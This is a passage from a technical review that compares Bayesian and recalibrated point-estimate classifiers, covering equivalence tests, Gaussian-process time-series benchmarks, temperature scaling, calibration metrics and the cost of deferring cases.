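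Of the 199 significant differences, the Bayesian test classified 142 as larger than one point and six as equivalences, and left 51 undecided. With the prior used, it has the same distribution for the average difference as the ordinary test. Its conclusions differ because it counts differences within one point as equivalent, and a non-Bayesian could reach much the same conclusions with confidence intervals.

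To compare two classifiers over all the datasets at once, they use a Bayesian signed-rank test. It gives the datasets random weights, averages the accuracy differences within every pair of datasets, and finds which of the three regions holds the most weight. It repeats this 150,000 times. The probability of equivalence is the share of repetitions in which the middle region comes out on top. Three of their ten comparisons show how little the Wilcoxon $p$-value reveals about equivalence:

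| Classifiers | Wilcoxon $p$ | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes and J48 decision tree | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| J48 and a variant of J48 | < 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The first two $p$-values are similar and neither is significant, even though the first pair is almost certainly equivalent and the second almost certainly is not. On 20 of the 54 datasets, naive Bayes and the decision tree differed by more than one point with at least 95% probability. Presumably each won on some of them, so the differences largely cancelled in the Wilcoxon test. The last pair is significantly different but equivalent in practice, because the variant nearly always won, but only by a tiny margin.

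With more data, a trivial difference is more likely to be statistically significant. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated pairs of classifiers whose true difference was trivial. With 50 datasets, the signed-rank test gave a significant result in about a quarter of the simulations. The paper's own test, which models the results within each dataset as well as the differences between datasets, could identify such classifiers as equivalent.

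The Bayesian signed-rank test has critics too. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out that the test's inventors proposed an equivalence region only for accuracy, so anyone using the test with another score must first decide which differences matter. It also warns against using the test to compare many classifiers at once, because it was designed for pairs. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) is more favourable and suggests that the Bayesian probabilities could replace Wilcoxon $p$-values in its own grid of pairwise results.

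A one-point limit is also debatable. A drop from 80% to 79% accuracy increases the number of errors by 5%, while a drop from 99% to 98% doubles it. Whether the increase matters depends on the consequences of the errors.

### Gaussian processes for time series

*Bayesian Learning from Sequential Data using Gaussian Processes with Signature Covariances* (Toth and Oberhauser, 2020) shows how these problems combine in a real benchmark. It builds GP classifiers for time series such as pen strokes, body movements and sensor readings. The kernel compares two series by their signatures, which are lists of features of the paths that the series trace. The first features are the total change in each coordinate, and the later ones are integrals that depend on the order in which the coordinates moved. Signatures let the kernel compare series of different lengths.

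Toth and Oberhauser's basic classifier, GP-Sig, applies the kernel to the series almost directly. GP-Sig-LSTM first transforms the series with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They ran both on 16 datasets and compared the results with the published accuracies of eight non-Bayesian classifiers. They found that the best of the eight had higher accuracy, but usually only slightly, and concluded that "the extra Bayesian advantages come at a small cost". Tóth (2024) repeats the conclusion in *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures*.

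The printed mean accuracies are 0.947 for GP-Sig, 0.948 for GP-Sig-LSTM, 0.962 for MUSE and 0.970 for MLSTMFCN. MUSE classifies series by the symbolic patterns in them, and MLSTMFCN is a deep network. GP-Sig-LSTM would then be 1.4 points less accurate than MUSE and 2.2 points less accurate than MLSTMFCN.

These means cover different datasets. Neither rival has a result on PEMS, a hard dataset with 963 measurements at every time step, where GP-Sig-LSTM reached only 76.3%. On the 15 datasets that all of them share, GP-Sig-LSTM's mean is 0.960 and GP-Sig's is 0.956. The comparisons then look quite different (the intervals come from a $t$-test over the 15 datasets):

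| GP classifier | Rival | Accuracy cost in points (95% interval) | GP wins, losses, ties | Sign test $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Sig-LSTM | MUSE | 0.2 (−2.0 to 2.4) | 6, 4, 5 | 0.75 |
| GP-Sig-LSTM | MLSTMFCN | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) | 3, 6, 6 | 0.51 |
| GP-Sig | MUSE | 0.7 (−1.5 to 2.8) | 5, 7, 3 | 0.77 |
| GP-Sig | MLSTMFCN | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1) | 0, 11, 4 | 0.001 |

GP-Sig-LSTM beats MUSE on more datasets than it loses. Its mean is slightly lower because of one dataset, Kick vs Punch, which has only ten test series. MUSE got all ten right and GP-Sig-LSTM averaged nine. One series in that dataset moves the 15-dataset mean by 0.67 points, about three times the gap between the two classifiers. Without Kick vs Punch, GP-Sig-LSTM leads by 0.5 points. But the interval is wide enough that a two-point loss of accuracy would also fit the results, so they are not evidence that the classifiers are equally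 accurate.

The comparison of GP-Sig-LSTM with MLSTMFCN is also inconclusive. A Wilcoxon test gives a $p$-value of about 0.14, lower than the sign test's 0.51 because most of the GP's losses were larger than its wins. Of the nine datasets that were not tied, three had gaps of only 0.1 or 0.2 points. MLSTMFCN's printed accuracies all appear to be rounded to whole points, so rounding alone could explain the order on those three.

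MLSTMFCN beat GP-Sig on all 11 datasets where they differed, by between 0.6 and 4.7 points. Such a one-sided record would be very unlikely if the two were equally good, even after multiplying the $p$-value by eight to allow for the number of rivals. Toth and Oberhauser's remark about a small loss of accuracy comes at the end of their discussion of GP-Sig, and the loss against this rival appears to be real. GP-Sig's average gap is only 0.4 points larger than GP-Sig-LSTM's, but the evidence for it is far stronger because GP-Sig lost so consistently.

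Leaving out PEMS makes the means comparable, but it also removes a dataset on which the GPs did badly. Five of the eight competing methods have a PEMS result, and four of those five beat GP-Sig-LSTM on it. One of the four, gRSF, has a reported accuracy of 100% on PEMS and has results on all 16 datasets. Its mean accuracy is 0.955, which is 0.7 points higher than GP-Sig-LSTM's. Each of the two methods was more accurate on six datasets, and they tied on four.

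The results also vary a good deal between training runs. Toth and Oberhauser trained each GP five times and reported standard deviations. On PenDigits, which has 10,692 test series, MLSTMFCN leads GP-Sig-LSTM by 4.2 points. That is about 14 standard errors if the choice of test series is the only source of error. But GP-Sig-LSTM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 points between runs, so a single run could easily have come within a point or two of MLSTMFCN. GP-Sig trails MLSTMFCN by 1.5 points, and this gap is steadier because GP-Sig's standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

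In an extreme case, a GP with an ordinary kernel on top of an LSTM averaged 23% accuracy on a set of handwritten characters, with a standard deviation of 33 points. One good run and four failures would produce figures like these.

Weighting the datasets equally adds to the noise, because five of the 15 shared datasets make up a third of the mean but have only 10 to 29 test series each, 83 in all. On four of these five, GP-Sig-LSTM, MUSE and MLSTMFCN all scored 100%, so those four don't show which method is more accurate. Tóth acknowledges a reviewer's comment that several of the datasets have a strong signal relative to their noise.

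Several features of the study limit what even a clear gap could show:

- Toth and Oberhauser copied the rivals' accuracies from earlier papers, and took MLSTMFCN's from the paper that introduced MUSE. The rivals therefore had different tuning, and nobody can run McNemar's test without their individual predictions.
- The GPs used validation NLL to decide when to stop training, which may have cost them some accuracy. They also worked with very long series cut down to 500 time steps.
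- The classifiers use different features, so a deficit may come from the kernel, as it does for GP classifiers on photographs.

Toth and Oberhauser's largest omission is that they did not measure NLL or calibration for any of the eight non-Bayesian classifiers. They measured NLL only for their own GPs and three other GP classifiers. GP-Sig and GP-Sig-LSTM had mean NLLs of 0.180 and 0.175, far better than the 0.42 to 0.60 of the other three. The study therefore estimates how much accuracy the GPs give up, but does not test whether their probabilities are better than those of non-Bayesian classifiers such as MUSE and MLSTMFCN.

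### Rankings that change with the training data

Two studies from 2026 trained Bayesian networks many times on small samples to see how reliable a single result is. Most of their evidence comes from regression, where the network predicts a number. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measures how far the predicted distribution lies from the observed value, so lower is better.

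Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on five regression datasets. For each training size between 30 and 500, they drew 50 random subsets of the training data, trained every method from scratch on each subset and scored it on a fixed test set. A statistical model of the 50 scores then gave the probability that one method was better than another on average. For Monte Carlo dropout against a deep ensemble, the probabilities that dropout was better were:

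| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the concrete data, the methods are so close that 50 repetitions rarely separate them, but more repetitions would settle which is better. On the synthetic and energy data, strong evidence favors one method when there is little training data and the other when there is a lot. The better method therefore seems to depend on the amount of training data, and more repetitions would not produce a single winner.

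The probabilities near 0 and 1 may be somewhat too extreme. The energy dataset had only 538 training examples, so subsets of 200 overlap heavily, as training sets do in cross-validation. Each dataset also had one fixed test set, so the probabilities don't account for error due to the choice of test examples.

Even a ranking that is certain on average may not show up in the next experiment. Zhan and colleagues define the minimum detectable difference as the gap two methods must have for a new experiment, with one run of each, to put them in the right order 80% of the time:

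$$\text{MDD} = 0.84\,\sqrt{V + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the remaining uncertainty about the average gap, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores between repetitions. (An appendix to the paper gives the multiplier as 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the reported results fit 0.84.)

With 50 training examples from the synthetic dataset, dropout's average CRPS was 0.015 better than the ensemble's, and the probability that it was truly better was essentially 1. But this gap was smaller than the minimum detectable difference of 0.021, and a new experiment would have ranked dropout first only 72% of the time. Raising that to 80% took 200 training examples. This standard is lenient because the new experiment only has to get the order right, not show a significant difference, and a coin toss would get the order right half the time.

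The ranking is unstable mostly among the Bayesian methods. On the four real datasets, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop and the deep ensemble each beat the MAP network with a probability of at least 0.95 at nearly every training size. But the MAP network was a weak baseline, because the error bars it learned to predict were far too narrow. Its 90% intervals often contained almost none of the true values.

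In the second study, *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated training 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples, on six regression datasets. They measured how far a randomly chosen run typically fell from the average of all 50. This typical error was below 10% at every size for Monte Carlo dropout on the robot-arm data. For the MAP network it peaked at 40% with 500 examples, and only 14% of single runs came within 10% of the average. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, the MAP network's error peaked at 94% with 100 examples.

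More data did not always make a single run more reliable. For MAP networks and deep ensembles, variation between runs peaked at intermediate dataset sizes on several real datasets, while dropout became steadily more stable as the data grew. Zhan and colleagues attribute the peaks partly to the loss function. When a network predicts its own error bars, training can widen them after a poor prediction, which weakens the gradient that would correct the prediction. A modified loss that limits this effect removed most of the irregularity on the three datasets where they tried it. Longer training and picking the best of several restarts on the robot-arm data helped only partly.

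Each repetition in the paper used a new random subset of the training data as well as a new seed, although the title refers to "single-seed benchmarks". The errors therefore combine the effects of both. On a standard benchmark, where everyone trains on the same images, varying only the seed would probably change the results less.

Classifiers don't learn error bars in this way, and the peaks did not appear when Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four two-class datasets. The variance of the Brier score fell steadily with more training data for every method. Still, at the training sizes where results varied most, single runs were typically off by 14% to 18%, compared with 6% to 8% at other sizes. For a classifier with an average Brier score of 0.10, the larger error would put a typical run 0.014 to 0.018 away from that average. Neither study measured how much accuracy varied.

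## Recalibrating a point-estimate classifier instead

People accept lower accuracy from a Bayesian classifier because they expect better probabilities. Another way to improve the probabilities, with less computation, is to train the most accurate point-estimate classifier available and correct its confidence afterwards. The simplest correction has one adjustable number, takes less than a second to fit and leaves every predicted label unchanged. On data like the training set, it removes most of a typical network's overconfidence. The main reasons left to give up accuracy are therefore better probabilities on unfamiliar data and information that a single network's output doesn't contain.

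### One number fitted after training

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by the same positive number, $T$, before converting them to probabilities. Despite the name, it is unrelated to posterior temperature. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 2$. The network is less confident at $T = 2$, but the scores stay in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change.

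A practitioner chooses $T$ by minimising the NLL on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this search is easy because the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$. At the best value, the NLL on the held-out examples equals the NLL expected under the classifier's own probabilities. The method fails if the classifier gets every held-out example right, because the best $T$ is then zero, which would make the classifier certain of every prediction. A simple safeguard is to forbid values of $T$ below 1.

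Classifiers A and B from the first section show how much one number can do. A got 95 of 100 answers right with 99.9% confidence in each, and B got 93 right with 93% confidence. A temperature of 2.35 lowers A's confidence to 95%:

| Score | A | A, rescaled | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| NLL | 0.346 | 0.199 | 0.254 |
| Brier score | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.130 |
| ECE | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |

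B no longer has a better result than A on any score. The example is idealised because it assumes that A gives every answer the same confidence and that its accuracy on the held-out data is also 95%.

Real networks come fairly close to it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100. They also found that networks become overconfident partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse. Training can thus make an ordinary network more accurate while making its probabilities worse, and temperature scaling corrects the probabilities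 without reducing accuracy.

### Corrections that can change the label

A single temperature cannot correct a network that is too confident about cats and not confident enough about dogs. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, replacing the score $z_k$ with $a_k z_k + b_k$. This can change the label. If the scores are 2.0 for cat and 1.9 for dog, adding an offset of 0.2 to the dog score changes the label from cat to dog. Matrix scaling makes each new score a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. For 100 classes it has 10,100 numbers to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes a label.

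For two classes, isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, without assuming a formula for its shape. If only 45% of the held-out examples with predictions near 0.55 turn out positive, the corrected probability there is about 0.45, and the predicted label changes from positive to negative. With more classes, the usual approach corrects each class separately and rescales the results to add up to one, which can also change the order of the classes.

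*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) keeps the trained classifier and corrects its output with a Gaussian process. Because the process is applied only to that output, its kernel compares single numbers instead of photographs. The same latent function transforms every class's score, and its prior is centred on leaving the scores unchanged. The predicted labels stay the same if the fitted function is increasing, but the method does not constrain it to be.

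### CalArena

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran the largest comparison of these methods in May 2026. They tested 19 corrections for two-class problems and 19 for problems with more classes, on nearly 2,000 combinations of a dataset and a trained model:

| Type of model | Examples | Datasets | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models | Logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees | 169 | 1,352 |
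| Recent tabular models | TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2, LimiX, RealMLP | 38 | 398 |
| Image networks | ResNets, DenseNets, vision transformers | 9 | 33 |
| ImageNet networks | Convolutional networks, vision transformers | 1 | 8 |

Each method learned its correction from a model's saved probabilities on validation data and then applied it to the test data. Berta and colleagues scored the methods mainly by how much they reduced the Brier score, because transforming a classifier's output cannot improve its ability to tell cases apart. Any reduction must therefore come from better calibration, and any information a method discards raises the score. They ranked methods by how often each beat the others, and also recorded NLL, ECE and accuracy.

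For two classes, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, which all fit a logistic curve with two or three parameters. For more than two classes, the best method was structured matrix scaling, a version of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the number of classes and examples. Structured vector scaling and plain vector scaling came next. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, the best method was a mixture of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution.

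The effects on accuracy varied enormously. The table shows averages for problems with more than two classes, including histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin:

| Method | Fall in Brier score, six image sets | Accuracy change (points) | Fall in Brier score, ImageNet | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | +0.83 | – | – |
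| Vector scaling | 0.048 | +0.62 | 0.000 | −0.11 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.042 | +0.16 | −0.015 | −1.01 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −4.39 | – | – |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.051 | −10.92 | −0.651 | −73.73 |

A good correction can therefore make a network slightly more accurate, so a Bayesian alternative has to match a higher accuracy. The 95% interval for the gain from structured matrix scaling is 0.35 to 1.31 points, which is probably too narrow because it treats the 20 combinations as independent although they share six datasets. On two-class tabular data, the three best methods changed accuracy by about 0.1 points or less, well within the margin of error.

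Recalibration improved tabular models much less. For recent models on problems with more than two classes, the best method lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003, and temperature scaling raised it slightly. Eight of these 11 models are pretrained networks like TabPFN, so the result fits the idea that imitating Bayesian prediction gives good probabilities without recalibration. This evidence is weak because Berta and colleagues chose each model's settings by validation NLL, which favours well-calibrated versions, and did not report the pretrained networks separately.

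### How a low calibration error can mislead

On the older models' two-class datasets, equal-count histogram binning reduced ECE by 2.4 points, more than any other method, but it also had the worst effect on Brier score and accuracy. On ImageNet, it improved ECE by 2.8 points and lowered accuracy by 74 points. With ten bins per class, the top bin holds a tenth of the images, but only about one image in a thousand belongs to the class. Every image in that bin therefore gets a probability of at most about 1% for the class, and a typical image is in the top bin for about 100 classes. The recalibrated classifier can hardly distinguish between those classes, so its accuracy is low, and ECE stays small because its confidence is low too.

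A correction can therefore improve ECE by discarding useful information from the network's predictions, much as a classifier that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input gets a perfect ECE.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 50 predictions have 82% confidence and 45 of them are right, while another 50 have 88% confidence and 40 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 gives two gaps of 0.08, so the ECE is 0.08. Narrow bins contain fewer predictions, which makes their gaps noisier. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at 80% confidence, the gap in that bin will average about 0.10 by chance alone.

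NLL and the Brier score need no bins, and both get worse when a method discards information. But one can improve while the other gets worse. On the older models' two-class datasets, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 0.002 but raised NLL by 0.16, presumably because it assigned almost zero probability to some events that happened. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because a few such cases can dominate NLL, but Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Readers can usually tell whether a correction did any damage if they have accuracy and at least one of these scores alongside the ECE.

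### Recalibrated networks against Bayesian ones

CalArena included no conventional Bayesian networks or GP classifiers, so its results don't show which approach is better. Some theoretical evidence favors recalibrating a point estimate. In the random features model, rescaling the most accurate point estimate worked better than a Laplace approximation. Many experiments are less informative because their baseline is a network that hasn't been recalibrated. For example, the AdamW baseline in Cong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments was severely overconfident, and a fitted temperature would probably have closed much of the gap to the Bayesian methods.

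In 2018, Tran and colleagues compared their GP hybrid with other models, including a recalibrated convolutional network. They judged the hybrid considerably better overall, although the recalibrated network had better ECE and Brier scores in some configurations. An ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as the hybrid. Since the hybrid also used dropout, much of its advantage may have come from dropout rather than the GP. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because an older GP hybrid still trailed after Tran and colleagues added dropout to its convolutional layers.

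In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles all had similarly low ECE on images like those in the training set. On such data, someone who only needs calibrated probabilities has little reason to average predictions from dropout or an ensemble.

Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on 600 images, and scaling raised its ECE from 0.138 to 0.255 and its NLL from 0.181 to 0.320. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a properly fitted temperature can't raise the NLL on the data used to fit it. Either the fit failed or those data did not resemble the test images. A single random pass with dropout left on gave a lower ECE than the unscaled network (0.090) but a slightly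 higher NLL (0.192).

Approximate Bayesian classifiers often need recalibration themselves. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which labels images pixel by pixel, fitted a temperature of 1.19 to a network with Monte Carlo dropout, so the network was still mildly overconfident after averaging. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) rescales the scores of each sampled network before averaging. Temperature scaling applied at that stage can change the predicted class. Suppose three sampled networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.01. The average is 0.54, so the first class is predicted. With $T = 2$ for each network, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.67 and 0.09, the average is 0.47, and the second class is predicted.

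### Held-out labels and the order of confidence

Recalibration needs labeled examples that the network did not train on. In principle a Bayesian classifier doesn't need them, because its prior and likelihood determine its confidence, but in practice researchers use validation data to choose the prior variance, the learning rate or the posterior temperature. Guo and colleagues note that the examples set aside for tuning can also be used for recalibration, so it often requires no extra labeled data. The Bayesian advantage should be largest when labels are scarce. Samplawski and colleagues found this with fine-tuned language models, though their result doesn't show how well a recalibrated point estimate would have performed.

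A second limit is that temperature scaling hardly changes how a classifier's answers rank by confidence. The ranking cannot change with two classes, but it can change a little with three. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another has 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. At $T = 2$ their top probabilities become 0.53 and 0.46, so the first input now ranks higher. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* found that scaling did not improve the choice of which pixels to pass to a person, and attributes this to the unchanged ranking.

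Averaging the sampled networks' predictions can change how inputs rank by confidence, because inputs on which the networks disagree get lower confidence relative to the others. Ovadia and colleagues found that high-confidence predictions on blurred photographs were more accurate from ensembles and dropout than from a temperature-scaled network. But a text classifier in which they made only the last layer Bayesian gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network.

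### Data unlike the training set

A temperature that suits the held-out examples may not suit later data. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with 80 combinations of distortion type and intensity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As the distortions grew stronger, the temperature-scaled network's ECE rose sharply. It stayed lower than the uncorrected network's, but dropout's was usually lower still, and ensembles of ten networks had the lowest. Doubling the width of a single network did not help at medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from their extra parameters. On a dataset of advertising clicks with scrambled features, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

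Not every Bayesian method shared this advantage. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal MNIST digits but was the most robust method on shifted ones. It performed poorly on the advertising data and was hard to get working on ImageNet. Methods that were Bayesian only in the last layer did worse than the ordinary network on distorted photographs, and a Gaussian process in the last layer was no better. Ensembles performed best, but Ovadia and colleagues classify them as non-Bayesian. The near-exact posterior that Izmailov and colleagues sampled also lost its accuracy advantage on corrupted images.

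Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under changes that occur in practice, such as new scanners, hospitals and staining methods. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Ensembles of three were better calibrated on the changed data than single networks, even after both were recalibrated in the same way. Single networks' calibration improved considerably when the calibration set also included photographs of textures unrelated to the task, about one for every ten normal images. Adding these photographs sometimes worsened calibration on familiar data, and it often worsened the calibration of ensembles. For ensembles, scaling each member before averaging worked best on changed data, while scaling the average usually worked better on familiar data.

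*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) also tested realistic changes in the data but, unlike Roschewitz and colleagues, compared Bayesian training methods. It found that ensembles of Bayesian approximations, each describing one solution, generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. On large fine-tuned language models, however, ensembling failed, Bayes by Backprop on the last layer was far more accurate than the other methods, and SWAG was the best calibrated.

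### Ignorance and noise

A classifier may give a class a probability of 0.6 because the labels for such inputs are mixed, or because it was trained on too few similar inputs. More training data would help only in the second case. Three sampled networks might all give 0.6 in the first case, and 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05 in the second. Both averages are 0.6, but the disagreement in the second case is a sign of too little data. A single network outputs only the 0.6, so any correction based only on that number must treat the two inputs alike.

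Tran and colleagues showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, so every answer was wrong. A deep recalibrated network was confident about many of the letters, while the GP hybrid and the dropout network were much less confident. In contrast, when Ovadia and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave the least certain predictions of all the methods. However, a high temperature also makes a network less certain about familiar images, so this result doesn't show that the network distinguished the house numbers from familiar images.

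*JUCAL* (2026) points out that an ensemble can overstate the uncertainty due to ignorance and understate the uncertainty due to noise, or the reverse. Applying a single temperature to the averaged prediction raises or lowers both together. *JUCAL* fits a separate factor for each, so it can increase the uncertainty due to ignorance while reducing the uncertainty due to noise. This requires several networks as well as held-out labels.

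## What calibrated probabilities are worth in decisions

If a classifier must answer every case and every mistake is equally bad, only its accuracy matters, and a Bayesian classifier that is one percentage point less accurate is worse. Probabilities help when someone can act on them, for example by sending a doubtful scan to a specialist, or by treating a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. The Bayesian classifier can then be the better choice despite its lower accuracy, but only if it identifies its own likely errors better than an ordinary network's softmax confidence does. In medical studies, Bayesian methods have sometimes done this, but often have not.

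### When to pass a case on

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing a case to a person costs $c$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

$$1 - p > c.$$

With $c = 0.2$, the system should defer whenever its confidence is below 80%. The penalty $c$ includes the person's mistakes as well as their time. If a specialist's time is worth 0.15 of an error and the specialist gets 5% of the deferred cases wrong, $c$ is 0.20.

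Now take three classifiers that each label 1,000 cases:

- Classifier A makes 50 errors and has 95% confidence in every answer.
- Classifier B makes 60 errors. It gives 100 cases only 60% confidence, and 40 of its errors are among them.
- Classifier C makes 50 errors. It gives 100 cases 67% confidence, and 33 of its errors are among them.

At $c = 0.2$, A never defers, because a 5% chance of error is too small to justify it, so its total loss is 50. B defers its 100 doubtful cases, for a loss of 20, and makes 20 errors on the rest, for a total of 40. C has the same loss from deferral but makes 17 errors on the rest, for a total of 37.

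| Classifier | Accuracy | Cost at $c = 0.1$ | Cost at $c = 0.2$ | Cost at $c = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 94% | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| C | 95% | 27 | 37 | 50 |

B has a lower total loss than A when $20 + 100c$ is below 50, or $c$ is below 0.3, except that when $c$ is below about 0.02, all three defer every case and tie. Deferring a share $m$ of the cases, with error rate $r$, reduces the loss by $m(r-c)$ per case. For B, the reduction is $0.1 \times (0.4 - 0.2) = 0.02$, or two points, which is more than the one point of accuracy it gives up.

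A and C are equally accurate, and both can be perfectly calibrated, but C's cost is 26% lower at $c = 0.2$ because it separates likely errors from likely successes. Calibration doesn't guarantee that separation, but it makes it usable. If C gave its doubtful cases 90% confidence, the rule would never defer them at $c = 0.2$, and C's cost would equal A's. Temperature scaling or choosing the cutoff on held-out data could correct this.

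When some mistakes are worse than others, probabilities matter even if deferral is impossible. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ for calling the patient healthy and $1-p$ for calling them ill, so "ill" is the better answer once $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A classifier that reports 9% for patients whose actual risk is 20% would wrongly send them home. If deferral is also possible, with a loss of 0.5, it has the lowest expected loss for any $p$ between 5% and 50%.

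### Softmax confidence is a strong rival

Researchers call deferral "selective prediction" and call the share of cases a classifier answers its "coverage". According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the trade-off between coverage and error in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017. Their method, which needs no posterior, uses the highest softmax probability as the confidence score and chooses a cutoff that guarantees a desired error rate with high probability.

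*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. With this ordering, a classifier with accuracy $a$ could answer a share $a$ of the cases without a mistake. At 90% coverage, for example, a perfect ordering would make C 100% accurate. Its actual accuracy is 98.1%, so the gap is 1.9 points, compared with 5 points for A.

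Rabanser and Papernot showed that noisy labels, a weak model, badly ordered confidence, small samples, imperfect training and changes in the data can all contribute to the gap. They tested several confidence scores on CIFAR-100 with three network designs. Temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging changed the order of the cases. They beat plain softmax confidence in this experiment but took five times the computation, and no other approximation to Bayesian averaging was tested. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against vector scaling for this purpose. It raised accuracy in the CalArena comparison, but other researchers have found that it makes the ordering of errors worse.

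The results were less favourable in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), which compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG and ensembles of three. The main measure was the AUC for detecting errors, which is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. No method consistently beat the plain softmax score, and this held when the study repeated the methods that needed less computation with two other network designs.

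The ensembles classified better than single networks on all six datasets, though only marginally on one, but they didn't rank their remaining errors consistently better. This may partly explain the disagreement with Rabanser and Papernot, because the gap they measure tends to shrink as a classifier makes fewer errors, even if its ranking is no better. In that case, the user benefits from higher accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates.

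Plain softmax confidence ranked errors with an AUC above 0.75 on every dataset, compared with 0.79 for C and 0.80 for B. An ordinary network may therefore be much closer to C than to A, in which case B gains nothing for its lower accuracy. Losing a point of accuracy is worthwhile only if a Bayesian classifier ranks its errors clearly better than softmax confidence does.

### Referral in diabetic retinopathy screening

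Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, but doctors can prevent much of the harm if they detect the disease early. Screening produces many photographs and few serious cases, which makes it a natural test of deferral. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks with dropout on 35,126 photographs and tested them on 53,576 others. They made predictions with Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty by the spread of the samples.

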